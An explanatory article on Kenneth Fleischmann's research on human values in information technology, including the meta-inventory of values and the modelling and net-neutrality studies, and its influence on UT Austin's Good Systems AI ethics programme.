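# Kenneth Fleischmann's human-values research and the Good Systems programme at UT Austin

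## What is Good Systems, and what does Fleischmann mean by human values?

Good Systems is a research programme on the ethics of artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. It is one of the university's "grand challenges", campus-wide programmes that each address one large social problem over several years, and was the third and last to start under the university's Bridging Barriers initiative. UT Austin's *Good Systems Grand Challenge Launched* (2019) dates the launch to 20 September 2019 and lists more than two dozen departments and units as members. In *Good Systems team hosts fireside chat to celebrate launch* (2019), from the student newspaper The Daily Texan, the first chair described an eight-year plan. The team would spend 2019 to 2023 defining and developing good systems, and 2023 to 2027 on implementation in the technology sector and in government. Fleischmann and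 Bhat's *Changing of the Chairs* (2026) still describes 2026–27 as the final year.

That first chair was Kenneth R. Fleischmann, an information scientist. A UT Austin faculty profile, *Ken Fleischmann*, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and anthropology from Case Western Reserve University (1999), and a master's degree (2002) and doctorate (2004) in science and technology studies from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. An online bibliography, *Kenneth R. Fleischmann*, adds posts at Florida State, Drexel and Maryland before the move to Texas. Fleischmann chaired Good Systems in its first year, handed over to the urban planning scholar Junfeng Jiao in August 2020, and chaired it again in 2025–26. The transportation engineer Chandra Bhat is the current chair.

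Fleischmann has presented the programme as a continuation of this career. In *Good Systems Enters Second Year*, Fleischmann (2020) claimed more than 20 years of work on the ethics of AI, going back to student days. ASIS&T's *Ken Fleischmann* (2021), a candidate's statement for the Association for Information Science and Technology, described Good Systems as the expansion of that research to a whole campus. But the older research was about information technology in general, and its common thread was human values. UT Austin's *Ken Fleischmann, Ph.D*, a staff page from Fleischmann's time as an associate professor, lists five fields, none of them AI: computational social science, science and technology studies, information ethics, value-sensitive design, and information and human values.

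### Two traditions

Science and technology studies is the social and historical study of how scientific knowledge and machines come about. Its scholars commonly hold that technology and society shape each other. Engineers build assumptions about people into a device, people use it in ways its makers did not foresee, and then both the device and the habits around it change. In *Designing AI Technologies that Benefit Society*, written for the programme's launch, Fleischmann (2019) borrowed the historian Melvin Kranzberg's maxim, "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." Fleischmann took this to mean that judging a technology requires considering who designed it, for what purpose, and who uses it. In 2026, Fleischmann reported that the programme's six core research teams had converged on a similar idea, that society shapes the effects of AI systems as much as technology does.

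All this is of limited help to someone who has to design something. Value-sensitive design is meant for that person. It is a method for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology, and *About VSD*, a page on the method's own website, places its beginnings in the 1990s. As Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, set it out, the method combines three kinds of investigation, and a team goes back and forth between them:

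- Conceptual investigations ask who the stakeholders are, including people whom a system affects though they never use it, which values are at stake for them, and how to trade one value against another.
- Empirical investigations study the people, through interviews, observation, surveys or experiments.
- Technical investigations study the technology itself, and ask which values its properties make easier or harder to realise.

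Their example of browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows why the order is not fixed. Friedman and several co-workers started with the concept of informed consent and broke it into five parts: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then judged Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999 by these criteria, and found that a newly installed browser in 1999 still accepted every cookie without telling the user. So they redesigned the Mozilla browser to show each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise. Tests of the redesign led the team to revise the concept by adding a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent may stop paying attention and click through them all.

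### The definition

To carry out a conceptual investigation, a researcher must be able to say what a value is. The word had no settled meaning in 2010, when Cheng and Fleischmann compared seven earlier definitions in *Developing a Meta-Inventory of Human Values*. The psychologists Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz had each defined a value as a belief about desirable ends or ways of behaving. Two other sources defined it as a "conception" of the desirable, another as a set of "operating criteria for action", and Braithwaite and Blamey as a principle. Friedman and colleagues defined it most plainly, as what a person or group considers important in life. Cheng and Fleischmann summarized the seven definitions by saying that values "serve as guiding principles of what people consider important in life."

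They credit "guiding principles" to Braithwaite and Blamey and "important in life" to Friedman and colleagues. The first credit is a little loose, because the sentence they quote from Braithwaite and Blamey has "principles for action". "Guiding" is closer to Schwartz, for whom a value "guides selection or evaluation of behavior, people, and events". Still, both halves of the new definition are useful. Friedman and colleagues' phrase is very broad on its own, and their examples of things people value range from friendship and clean air to morning tea. Morning tea may be important to someone, but hardly anyone guides their life by it, so "guiding principles" excludes it.

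Rokeach and Schwartz both included comparison in their definitions, in that a person prefers a value to its opposite or ranks it against other values. Cheng and Fleischmann's summary leaves this out. It also includes no test of whether people are right to care about what they care about, so wealth counts as a value just as honesty does. Friedman and colleagues are more concerned with this question. They list values "with ethical import" and ask whether a moral value, such as a right to privacy, should outweigh an aesthetic preference. Researchers can use Fleischmann's definition to find out which values people hold and where those values conflict, but surveys can't settle which values should take priority.

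The 2019 launch essay repeats the definition almost word for word and gives freedom, honesty, creativity, equality and wealth as examples, all of which are on the 2010 list. In a 2026 Good Systems interview, *'We Chose the Right Problem'*, Fleischmann again explained people's values as "what they consider important in life".

### The meta-inventory

A value inventory is a fixed list of values. Researchers use one to survey people, who rank or rate the values, or to analyse texts by labelling passages with the values they express. Psychologists, management scholars and others had each drawn up their own inventories, and Cheng and Fleischmann set out to condense these into a single list for both uses, which they called a meta-inventory.

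They started from 12 inventories dating from 1962 to 2006. They included only lists that named separate, specific values, which ruled out broad schemes such as Geert Hofstede's four dimensions of work values. The inventories still varied widely in length. The shortest, the Comparative Emphasis Scale, has four values, while Schwartz's survey has 56 and a questionnaire that England designed for business managers in 1967 has 66 concepts.

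Cheng and Fleischmann first removed items that did not fit their definition, such as the employees, customers and co-workers on England's list, who are people and not values. They grouped the remaining items by similarity of meaning into 48 value concepts, then kept the 16 that appeared in some form in at least five of the 12 inventories.

| Inventories containing the value (of 12) | Values |
|---|---|
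| 9 | freedom, helpfulness |
| 8 | accomplishment, honesty, self-respect |
| 6 | broad-mindedness, creativity, equality, intelligence, responsibility, social order, wealth |
| 5 | competence, justice, security, spirituality |

Freedom shows how the grouping works. The word appears in only three of the 12 lists: Rokeach's, Schwartz's and Bernthal's hierarchy of values for management decisions. Elsewhere the nearest item is "autonomy" or "independence". Schwartz also has "choosing own goals", and England has "liberalism". Cheng and Fleischmann treated all of these as one concept, which they named freedom and counted in nine lists. They excluded obedience because it appears in only four: England's, Rokeach's, Schwartz's and McDonald and Gandz's list of shared organisational values.

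### Problems with the count

The rule of five is less objective than it looks, because the grouping decides most of the results before anyone counts. Without grouping, freedom would have scored three and failed. Competence reaches five only because Cheng and Fleischmann assigned to it an item that Bird and Waters call "organizational responsibility". They had a reason, since Bird and Waters define the term by less waste and more efficiency. But only one judgement of this kind separates competence from obedience, which missed the list. The tally for freedom also contains a slip. The comparison table credits a consumer survey called the List of Values with "autonomy", which is not among the nine items that the same paper gives for that survey. Correcting this would leave freedom with eight, still enough to make the list.

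The 12 inventories are also not all independent of one another. Cheng and Fleischmann report that the List of Values draws on Rokeach's survey. Other instruments were based on that survey too, so a value Rokeach included was more likely to appear in several inventories.

For a scholar of information technology, the more serious problem is that only one of the inventories, Friedman and colleagues' list of 13 values, concerns the design of technology. Cheng and Fleischmann classify four of the others as measuring the values of individuals in general, four those of managers, two those of people at work and one those of consumers. A value that matters mainly in dealings with computers therefore has little chance of appearing in the five needed for inclusion. Privacy is in two inventories and trust in three, so both are left out. Courtesy, calmness and environmental sustainability are also missing,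 which brings the number of omitted technology values to five. Some of the other eight are grouped oddly, with informed consent counted as a form of honesty and universal usability as a form of helpfulness.

The lost values matter to the later work. Fleischmann's everyday example of a value conflict in the launch essay is privacy against security, and only security is one of the 16. Good Systems (2024) now defines a good system by six values, including trust.

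Cheng and Fleischmann themselves report a different objection, which applies to any list of values that researchers draw up in advance. Hofstede had complained that each author makes a subjective selection from an unknown universe of values. Braithwaite and Law had doubted that literature searches, older questionnaires or a researcher's intuition would identify the values that mean something to the people under study. Cheng and Fleischmann raise this as a weakness of some of their 12 sources, but it applies equally to the meta-inventory, which came from a literature search through older questionnaires. An annotator with 16 labels will also tend to find those 16 values in a text, whatever else the writer cared about. One way around this would be to ask people first. Fleischmann recommended this in the 2026 interview, where he advised talking to the people a technology is for and learning what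 they need and value.

Cheng and Fleischmann answered in 2010 that researchers should tailor the list to each field rather than use it as it stands. They called their selection of inventories "by no means exhaustive". For hearings on information policy, they proposed applying the 16 values to testimony, combining those that annotators kept confusing, discarding those that rarely came up, and then repeating the exercise for other subjects. This is a fair reply to the complaint about ambiguous categories. It does less for privacy and trust, because combining and discarding cannot restore values that the count has already removed.

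Later studies did adapt their lists of values to the material, although they did not always start from the meta-inventory. Koepfler and Fleischmann (2011), in *Classifying values in informal communication*, adapted it to tweets. Fleischmann, Takayama and colleagues (2015), in *Thematic Analysis of Words that Invoke Values in the Net Neutrality Debate*, had annotators label testimony with values from "a prior meta-analysis", presumably the meta-inventory. But Cheng, Fleischmann and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Innovation and Wealth in the Net Neutrality Debate*, used Schwartz's survey for a pilot study and developed their categories from that. The ten values they name at the start include power and nature, which the 2010 count had dropped, and innovation, which was not among the 48 concepts. So adapting a list to a field can bring in values that the general list lacks, at least when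 researchers start again from a longer list.

Jes Koepfler's 2014 dissertation, *Values and Self-Presentation in Online Communication by Stakeholders Related to Homelessness*, which Fleischmann co-directed, is the most thorough of these adaptations. Koepfler also began with Schwartz's values, and spent six months with a second coder revising the instructions for identifying them in tweets by homeless people, their advocates and support organisations. The two repeatedly checked whether they gave the same tweet the same label. Such agreement makes a coding scheme reliable, but it can't show whether the people who wrote the tweets would have chosen the same words for what matters to them.

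## What did Fleischmann's earlier research find about values in technology?

In *Information and Human Values* (2013), Fleischmann looked back on 15 years of research and connected three literatures that had mostly developed separately. Social psychologists such as Rokeach and Schwartz study which values people hold and how to measure them. Scholars of librarianship write about the profession's core values, such as access to information. The third literature, value-sensitive design, comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.

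The book appeared in November 2013 but is dated 2014. It has one chapter each on education, technology and communication, and each chapter reviews a series of earlier studies. The book closes with a research agenda and a "values and design cycle", Fleischmann's scheme for studying values in information.

### Educational simulations

The education case began with Fleischmann's doctoral research on software that lets school students dissect simulated frogs and medical students dissect simulated human bodies. Fleischmann interviewed 61 designers, teachers and students, spent 105 hours observing design laboratories, conferences and classrooms, and examined 20 simulations.

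Fleischmann (2005), in *Virtual dissection and physical collaboration*, asked how moving dissection to a computer affected group work. Students usually dissect in groups of two to six that share a specimen, so one can cut while another follows the manual and a third looks things up in the textbook. The Digital Frog 2, a program for schools, put the specimen, instructions and textbook on one screen, and its designers expected each student to use it alone.

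Fleischmann watched a high school biology teacher use the program for a week. The school was short of computers, so some students shared them in groups of up to four. One student worked the program while the others watched and copied the results. The teacher thought sharing slowed the class and encouraged chatter, and would have preferred one student per computer. The program came with worksheets, which would have given a second student something to do, but neither the teacher nor the students thought of dividing the work.

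Fleischmann argued that a shared assumption shaped the activity: designers, teachers and students all took a computer to be for one person, and this outweighed what they knew about dissection. If he is right, better designers alone could not have solved the problem, because the teacher would still have wanted the students to work separately. Fleischmann also concluded that people tend to use single-user software alone. The week in the classroom doesn't fit this conclusion well, since a shortage of machines was enough to make students share. The classroom evidence also comes from one program in one school, and Fleischmann did not measure whether students who worked alone learned less.

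In a 2005 paper, Fleischmann wrote of "assumptions" rather than "values", but his recommendations make the values fairly clear. He recommended that designers give students separate roles, leave time for discussion, and include the normal variation between bodies. Medical students see that variation when they visit another team's table. The Visible Human Project, a digital anatomy built from one man and one woman, leaves it out, and the male body had become the standard for many simulations. The software also raised the question of how to treat animals. Fleischmann had already written about its connection to animal advocacy in *Frog and Cyberfrog are friends* (2003).

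### Computational models

Computational models are programs that represent part of the world in order to predict outcomes or support decisions. Companies and governments use them for purposes where bad design can do more harm than it does in a frog program, where it wastes a biology lesson. The people who act on a model's results often did not build it, and the people affected by the decisions may not know it exists.

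Fleischmann's main collaborator on this research was William A. Wallace, who had edited the 1994 collection *Ethics in Modeling*. In it, Richard Mason asked modellers to make two promises, which he called covenants. A model should be faithful to the relevant facts and to the values of the people who will use it. Tuana (2015) explains in *Coupled Ethical-Epistemic Analysis in Teaching Ethics* that Fleischmann and Wallace added transparency as a third covenant in 2005. They reasoned that a client who can see how a model works can check whether the modeller has kept the first two promises, and can notice when the model is malfunctioning.

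Tuana supports the third covenant but points out that modellers and users do not always know which values are involved, and modellers can't disclose assumptions they haven't noticed. Tuana gives the example of scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, who debated whether data on melting ice sheets were robust enough to use in projections of sea-level rise. Leaving the data out could make the projections too low, which matters to anyone who relies on them to prepare for rising seas, even though the choice looks like ordinary scientific caution. Tuana therefore wants modellers to identify values through interviews and similar techniques before trying to disclose them.

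#### Why modellers wanted transparency

Fleischmann and Wallace followed the argument of the 2005 paper with evidence in *Ensuring Transparency in Computational Modeling* (2009), which draws on 14 interviews with modellers at one company's research laboratory. They defined transparency as a model's capacity to be clearly understood by all stakeholders, especially its users. The interview questions were about values in general and did not mention transparency, so the modellers who talked about it raised it themselves. The reasons they gave fell into three groups.

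The political reasons concerned who has control. Users are accountable for the decisions they make with a model, which is hard to manage if they don't understand it. One modeller had rejected a plan to turn a manual process into a black box, a model whose workings users can't see, saying, "I don't like taking things away from people who know what they're doing."

The economic reasons had more to do with the company's interests. One modeller described a visualisation that helped the company explain its decisions to customers. Another, who had worked on a model for pricing deals, said a dealmaker on commission would like a black box because only the dealmaker would then know the constraints. The company wanted the right price, and a model that others could inspect made it harder for a dealmaker to put commission first. In this case, transparency helped the employer monitor its staff rather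 than empower users.

The legal reason came from a single case, in which some users expected to have to justify their decisions in court and so needed a model they could interpret.

Interviews with 14 volunteers at one company can show that some modellers care about transparency without prompting, and why, but not how common the concern is. People who volunteer for interviews about values probably care more about values than colleagues who decline, and Fleischmann and Wallace warn of self-selection and say that the sample is not representative. They also don't report how many of the 14 brought up transparency. Because they interviewed only modellers, the evidence that openness empowered users comes from the people who built the models.

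#### Transparency at each stage

Fleischmann and Wallace then divided modelling into five stages, which they took from the operations researcher Thomas Willemain, and looked at what transparency required in each.

1. **Problem context.** The modeller works out what problem the model should solve, and can make transparency one of the aims from the start.
2. **Model structure.** The modeller chooses a type of model. One considered only types that were easy to explain. Another liked Bayesian models, which can combine data with expert knowledge, and called them a "nice white box".
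3. **Model realisation.** The modeller fits the model to data and builds it in software. The modellers thought that users needed to follow the logic at this point, but did not need to read the code.
4. **Model assessment.** The modeller tests the model. One had built an explainable model as the main one and then "used the more black box stuff as a check on the primary".
5. **Model implementation.** Users put the model to work. One modeller was sure that openness had made users like the project better.

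The check in the fourth stage helps address a common worry that an explainable model may be less accurate than an opaque one. If the two models give similar results, the modeller has some reason to think that little accuracy has been lost, and users still get the model they can understand. If the results differ, the modeller knows to investigate. Building two models takes extra work, and the check doesn't settle what to do if the opaque model turns out to be much better.

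The third stage shows how modest this kind of transparency was in practice. Under the definition, everyone with a stake in the model should have a clear understanding, but the modellers were content if users had an overview, and the modellers themselves judged what overview was adequate.

#### When values conflict

The dealmaker and the company wanted different things from the same model. Fleischmann and Wallace (2010), in *Value Conflicts in Computational Modeling*, made such conflicts their subject, and added an academic and a government laboratory to the corporate one. From interviews at all three they identified three conflicts that influence the success of the modelling process:

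- **Timeliness against completeness.** A modeller with a deadline may have to hand over an unfinished model.
- **Innovation against reliability.** A new technique may do better than an old one, or may fail in ways that nobody has seen before.
- **Honesty against obedience.** A modeller whose results displease a superior may have to choose between reporting them and doing as told.

Honesty is the only one of these six values in the meta-inventory, which also omits transparency. Anyone using the inventory as a checklist in these laboratories would have had trouble describing what the modellers were struggling with.

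Fleischmann and Wallace found other conflicts that affect the success of the finished model, between modellers and their own organisation, between modellers and clients, and between clients and users. Conflicts between clients and users are easy to overlook because people often treat "the customer" as one person. A client may want quick and uniform decisions, while the employee who uses the model wants room for judgement. Under Mason's second covenant, modellers should be faithful to users' values, but this is of little help when the client wants something else.

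In *Computational Modeling and Human Values*, Fleischmann, Wallace and Grimes (2011) surveyed and interviewed modellers at the three laboratories. They found statistically significant differences between the laboratories in how modellers rated their own values and in how often values came up in each organisation. Researchers in the academic laboratory valued creativity more and values related to conformity less.

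Most people would have guessed this result, and the study's design limits what can be concluded from it. With one laboratory of each type, a difference between "academic" and "corporate" modellers could just as well be a difference between two particular workplaces. Fleischmann and colleagues therefore left generalisation to studies with more sites. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded the research, one aim was to learn how professional and organisational cultures shape modellers' values. But people who value creativity may prefer to work at universities, and that would produce the same result.

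In 2009, Fleischmann and Wallace proposed teaching transparency to modellers and writing it into professional codes, such as the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. Fleischmann, Hui and Wallace returned to these codes in *The Societal Responsibilities of Computational Modelers* (2017), a mixed-methods study of how modellers see their responsibilities to society and what part codes of ethics play. This shifted the research from conflicts within a project to modellers' responsibilities to people outside it.

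### Communication: the net neutrality debate

For the communication case, Fleischmann and several colleagues used content analysis, the systematic labelling of passages in a text. They chose it because interviews and surveys depend on people agreeing to take part and answering truthfully. Senators and telecoms executives may do neither, but their testimony at public hearings is on record.

Cheng and colleagues chose the American debate on net neutrality, the principle that companies selling internet access should not control how customers lawfully use the network or discriminate between providers of content. They took 28 written testimonies from a 2006 Senate hearing and a 2008 Federal Communications Commission hearing. They labelled each of the 2,294 sentences with any values it expressed or implied, and a second coder labelled 12 of the testimonies as a check.

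After the pilot study, the team replaced Schwartz's values with ten broader ones, which raised the number on which independent coders reached "substantial" agreement from two to five. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.77 for wealth and 0.60 for innovation. Effectiveness was the most common label in the debate, but agreement on it was among the lowest, at 0.32.

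#### What separated the two sides

Fourteen testimonies supported net neutrality, twelve opposed it and two were neutral. Only two of the ten values, innovation and wealth, differed to a statistically significant degree between supporters and opponents. Supporters invoked innovation 125 times and opponents 36 times, while supporters invoked wealth 195 times and opponents 344 times. The pattern also holds for each value's share of the labels, so longer testimonies don't explain it. Innovation accounts for 7% of the labels in supporters' testimonies and 2% in opponents', and wealth for 12% and 21%.

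Opponents of net neutrality regulation said it would reduce access providers' profits and discourage them from investing in their networks. Supporters said a neutral network had let companies such as Google and eBay grow. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the two sides may differ mainly in their time horizon, since innovation now can bring wealth later, but counting labels can't test this.

The numbers also warrant caution. If the two sides did not differ, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still produce two or more significant results by chance about 9% of the time. A sample of this size can also miss real differences. Supporters invoked independence 239 times and opponents 107 times, but the difference was not statistically significant.

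The wealth label was also very broad. The coders applied it to a sentence about changes in technology, markets and law that were "reshaping consumers' on-line experiences", because they reasoned that any discussion of consumers involves the pursuit of material possessions. Witnesses also write testimony to persuade, so the study shows which values each side appealed to in front of regulators. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the intentions behind those appeals may be different.

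#### Teaching software to label values

Reading thousands of sentences takes a long time, so the group tried to automate the work. Ishita (2019), in *Text Classification in Practice*, describes an early attempt on the same 28 testimonies. For each new sentence, the program looked for similar sentences that a person had already labelled, and used their values. The usual score for such a program is F1, which combines precision (the share of its labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds):

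F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best score was 0.45 out of 1. People also found the task hard. When five coders labelled the same four testimonies, their agreement was only 0.306 after correction for chance.

The group then enlarged the collection to 102 testimonies and, over four rounds of coding, adapted the meta-inventory to six values: freedom, honour, innovation, justice, social order and wealth.

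In *A Word-Scale Probabilistic Latent Variable Model for Detecting Human Values*, Takayama, Tomiura and colleagues (2014) present a program that infers a sentence's values from its individual words. It assumes that each word carries none, one or two of the six values, and that most carry none. A word's value can depend on the word before it, so "idea" indicates innovation when it follows "good" but indicates nothing alone. The program assigns the sentence every value that any of its words carries. The training data label only whole sentences, so the program has to estimate which words account for each label.

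For the main test, they used 20 testimonies that two annotators had labelled independently. They trained the program on the other 82, then scored both the program and the second annotator against the first annotator's labels, which they treated as correct.

| Value | F1, second annotator | F1, program |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.797 | 0.743 |
| Social order | 0.767 | 0.782 |
| Justice | 0.546 | 0.627 |
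| Freedom | 0.722 | 0.740 |
| Innovation | 0.741 | 0.685 |
| Honour | 0.461 | 0.162 |
| Average | 0.722 | 0.716 |

The difference between the averages is not statistically significant. The program found fewer than one in ten cases of honour, the rarest of the six values.

The comparison favours the program in one way, as Takayama and colleagues recognise. The program had learned from the first annotator's labels, so it had more evidence of how that person made decisions than another human would. This may be why it did so well on justice, the value the two people agreed on least. The test shows that software could imitate one trained annotator about as closely as a second annotator could. That is enough to make large studies cheaper, but any peculiarities in the first annotator's judgement would carry over to the whole collection.

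Researchers are still working on how to label text with human values automatically. Yeste (2026) found that language models with seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, were worse at labelling sentences with Schwartz's values than a group of classifiers trained for the task, when both had the same limit on computing power. Much larger models may well do better.

Fleischmann was also interested in which words express a value. For the 2015 study, he and his colleagues used a simpler program, which scored about 0.71. It produced a "values dictionary", a list of words with the values they indicate. The entries for freedom include "choice", "barrier", "gatekeeper" and "duopoly", which make sense in a debate about who controls the internet. But when two of the researchers sorted the 70 words for freedom into themes, they had to put 38, including "edit" and "greatly",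 into a junk category.

They described opposite pairs among the remaining themes, such as choice and restriction or riches and poverty, as value conflicts, citing the 2010 modelling study for the term. This use is much looser, because hardly anyone values poverty, whereas a modeller who has to choose between honesty and obedience gives up one thing people value for another.

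## Which Good Systems ideas came from that research, and which from others?

Fleischmann returned to the conflict between honesty and obedience in the September 2019 essay that introduced Good Systems. The essay lists three conflicts that can affect the design of AI. Fleischmann and Wallace had found the same three in the modelling process in 2010, and the essay gives them in the same words and order. The pairs are unusual, so Fleischmann almost certainly took them from that research. The definition of values clearly came from there too, because Fleischmann quoted the 2010 wording.

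The essay's five sample values are weaker evidence. All five are in the meta-inventory, but they are also in Schwartz's survey, and most people asked to name some values would think of freedom and honesty without a list. Fleischmann probably had the meta-inventory in mind, since he helped write it, but the choice of values doesn't prove that he did.

In his 2019 essay, Fleischmann applied the modellers' three conflicts from 2010 to AI in general and briefly explained each. He wrote, for instance, that firm deadlines lead to low-quality products and that bosses who ask for an honest opinion don't always want one. The extension is reasonable because AI developers also have deadlines and bosses, but the essay offers no evidence from them.

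The 2010 paper's other conflicts, such as those between clients and users, are about whose values prevail, a question Fleischmann's essay covers much less. The word "transparency" also doesn't appear in the essay, although Fleischmann had been publishing on transparency since 2005.

### The best solution and the good one

The essay's main argument starts from Fleischmann's definition of AI technologies as those that interpret data correctly, learn from it, and use what they have learned to identify the best solution to a problem. "Best" here usually means most accurate, precise or efficient. These measures show how well a system performs a task, but not whether anyone should have set the task or what happens to the people it affects. Fleischmann compared a system judged this way to an operation that counts as a success even if the patient dies.

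Fleischmann gave The Daily Texan (2019) the more realistic example of a program that had learned from historically racist data to predict which criminals would reoffend. Such a program could match its records closely and still be unjust, because the injustice is in the records. So Fleischmann defined a good system as a partnership between people and AI that addresses society's needs and values. Under that definition, an evaluation covers the people as well as the AI.

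The modelling studies contain a similar idea, since a modeller who considers only models that users can follow is putting users' understanding ahead of performance. But value-sensitive design is a closer precedent. In 2010, Cheng and Fleischmann described it as making ethically important values a central criterion, where designers had traditionally looked at usability, reliability and correctness. The 2019 argument is much the same, but about AI instead of information systems.

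The essay's explanation of why developers cause harm comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. His phrase "technological somnambulism" means sleepwalking through the development of technology, with developers following the routines they learned and seeing everyone around them do the same. Fleischmann's dissection study had described a case that fits this explanation, in which designers, teachers and students all assumed that a computer was for one person. It is unclear whether Fleischmann had that case in mind in 2019.

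In the programme's first workshop paper, *Good systems*, Fleischmann, Greenberg and colleagues (2019) planned a session for a November conference on computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people use computers to work together. They named three ethical trade-offs of AI at work: invasions of privacy, loss of autonomy and job displacement. They also proposed to discuss universal design (making a technology usable by everyone) and how researchers could work with experts in law and policy. Hardly any of this comes from the meta-inventory, which omits privacy and treats autonomy as a kind of freedom. Sherri Greenberg was from the university's school of public affairs, so the interest in policy may not have been Fleischmann's alone.

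### Before the essay

Good Systems had a name and a large group of people behind it more than two years before the essay. In 2016 the university asked its researchers to propose big problems to work on together. According to UT Austin News' *Discovery Across Disciplines* (2017), 830 authors from 16 schools and colleges responded with 125 concept papers. Jennifer Lyon Gardner, an assistant vice president for research, had to match the papers and avoided grouping them by topic, because that would have put all the health papers together and recreated the divisions the initiative was meant to break down.

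By May 2017, one of the six themes was already called Good Systems. Each theme included at least 25 papers and a few hundred researchers. After many more meetings, the university launched three grand challenges, and UT Austin (2021) put the internal funding for each at $10 million over eight to ten years. In the 2026 interview with Good Systems, Fleischmann also said planning began in 2016. He was therefore probably involved early, but so were many others.

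Good Systems (2022) published two letters written when the English professor Samuel Baker handed over the chair to Sharon Strover, a professor of journalism and media. Baker recalled meetings from January 2017 under the heading "Living the Good Life in a Tech-Driven World". One of his first tasks was to explain to colleagues that "the good life" meant the ethical, self-examined life that the ancient Greek philosophers sought, not a life of luxury.

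This differs from Fleischmann's starting point. The 2010 definition allows wealth as a value, so someone could devote a lifetime to wealth, live up to that value perfectly and still fail the Greek test. Baker was writing more than five years after the meetings and may have made the story neater than it was, but the "good" in Good Systems is easier to trace to this conversation than to the meta-inventory.

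Strover recalled joining the team that wrote an "AI and Ethics proposal", which became Good Systems, and said the name was meant to emphasise the ethical choices that AI presents. Strover and Baker were founding members of the executive team. Scholars from outside the university also contributed. Bridging Barriers' *Past Events* lists a discussion in September 2019, shortly before the launch, with Alan Liu of UC Santa Barbara on what makes infrastructure good, and for whom.

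Baker's letter also contains the most direct credit to Fleischmann, for mapping out the path the programme was following. Baker gave this credit jointly to Fleischmann and Junfeng Jiao, the second chair, and people are usually generous in handover letters. The letter is better evidence that Fleischmann helped set the direction after the launch than that the founding idea was Fleischmann's.

### Define, evaluate, build

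Fleischmann's essay set out three goals for the programme's first four years: to define a good system, agree on ways to evaluate one, and use the definition and evaluation methods to build good systems. A year later, Good Systems (2020) called this the Define-Evaluate-Build approach and said it was common to all the programme's scholarship.

- **Define** asks what "good" means for AI, given that values differ between people and groups and change over time.
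- **Evaluate** asks how to decide whether a technology is good once it is in use. The programme hoped for a framework that universities and industry would both adopt.
- **Build** asks how to make sure that new systems will be good. The answer in 2020 was mostly about education, through new ways of teaching design across disciplines.

The essay presents these as steps, because evaluating a system's goodness requires some idea of what goodness is. Good Systems' *RFP*, though, a call for second-year projects with a March 2020 deadline, invited teams to work on defining, evaluating or building without waiting for the first step to finish. This was practical, because philosophers would not settle the meaning of "good" by then, but it let teams build things before the programme had an agreed test for them. Evaluation "once an AI technology is in use" also fits badly with Fleischmann's warning in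 the essay against waiting to see what happens.

The approach resembles value-sensitive design, which also has three parts and begins from concepts, but the parts don't match very well. Friedman and colleagues include empirical studies of the people a technology affects, and Define-Evaluate-Build has no separate part for such studies. Baker used the same three verbs in 2022, when asking how traditions of ethical thought could help define what is good, and build and evaluate systems accordingly. By then the approach was in common use, and it is impossible to tell who first thought of it.

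### The values of 2020

In the same annual report, the programme wrote that people should develop AI "in accordance with broadly accepted values" and gave five examples of such values. Two of them are in the meta-inventory under the same names.

| Value in 2020 | In Cheng and Fleischmann's list of 16 | In Friedman and colleagues' list of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | absent | absent |
| Agency | nearest is freedom, which includes autonomy | nearest is autonomy |
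| Trust | absent | trust |
| Equality | equality | nearest is freedom from bias |
| Justice | justice | absent |

Transparency is missing from both lists, but it was the main subject of Fleischmann's work with Wallace, so it may have come from the modelling research. By 2020, though, nearly everyone who wrote about AI ethics was asking for transparency, and the programme could have taken the idea from any of them. Trust is also hard to place. It is missing from Fleischmann's old list, but it could still have come from Fleischmann, who by 2020 was leading a project on trust in public health information during the pandemic.

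Good Systems' list of values has kept changing. Its mission page names fairness, accountability, trust, transparency and democracy. *Partnerships are Vital to Our Mission* lists agency, transparency, trust, equity, justice and democracy. The *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes a good system as one that enhances agency, fosters trust and transparency, and supports an open and participatory society. Only trust and transparency appear in all four versions. The programme seems to have chosen its values to suit the moment, and there is no sign that anyone counted inventories to choose them.

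### Projects and partners

In its first year the programme gave ten projects $100,000 each. Fleischmann was on two of the teams. One interviewed Black and Latinx children about digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and the other interviewed people with visual impairments about privacy in technologies that describe images for them. The other eight projects covered topics ranging from Russian election advertisements to the cataloguing of audiovisual archives. None of the ten project descriptions in the 2020 report mentions a value inventory or the labelling of texts by value. The report lists a new paper that Fleischmann co-wrote on teaching software to classify values, but without the asterisk that marks works acknowledging money from Good Systems. The new programme thus gave a prominent place to Fleischmann's definition of values, but not to the methods that went with it in the 2010s.

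Another influence was public interest technology, a movement to train people who will use technology to solve public problems. The Ford Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and the think tank New America started a university network for it in 2019, and UT Austin was one of the 21 charter members. The network funded a conference on the Austin campus in March 2020, where people from 30 universities and colleges discussed how to prepare undergraduates for careers in government and non-profit organisations. The agenda came from the foundations, though it suited Fleischmann's interest in teaching ethics.

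The City of Austin brought Good Systems practical problems that a list of human values would not have suggested. At a workshop in February 2020, 45 city employees from 19 departments met 36 university researchers to look for shared interests, and teams then had a month to submit proposals. Seven joint projects followed, on problems such as finding broken pavements and signs, and sending ambulances to the right places for a paramedic service that handles up to 1,700 calls a week. In August the city council unanimously approved a $7.5 million agreement that made it easier for the city to contract with the university's researchers.

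The programme's chairs have also brought different interests. They have come from information science, urban planning, English, journalism, transportation engineering and aerospace engineering, which is Luis Sentis's field according to Good Systems event details.

Fleischmann's basic description of a good system has nevertheless lasted. The 2025 call for proposals offered $50,000 each to up to six teams for projects that "mobilize human-AI partnerships that address the needs and values of society", which is almost the phrase from the 2019 essay. The repetition is weaker evidence because Fleischmann was chair again at the time, but the programme had also used a version of the phrase in the 2020 report, after Jiao took over. Good Systems' *Seed Grant Projects* still describes the six winning teams' work with the words "define, evaluate and build". One team is using AI and maps to find the parts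 of Texas where maternity care is hardest to reach.

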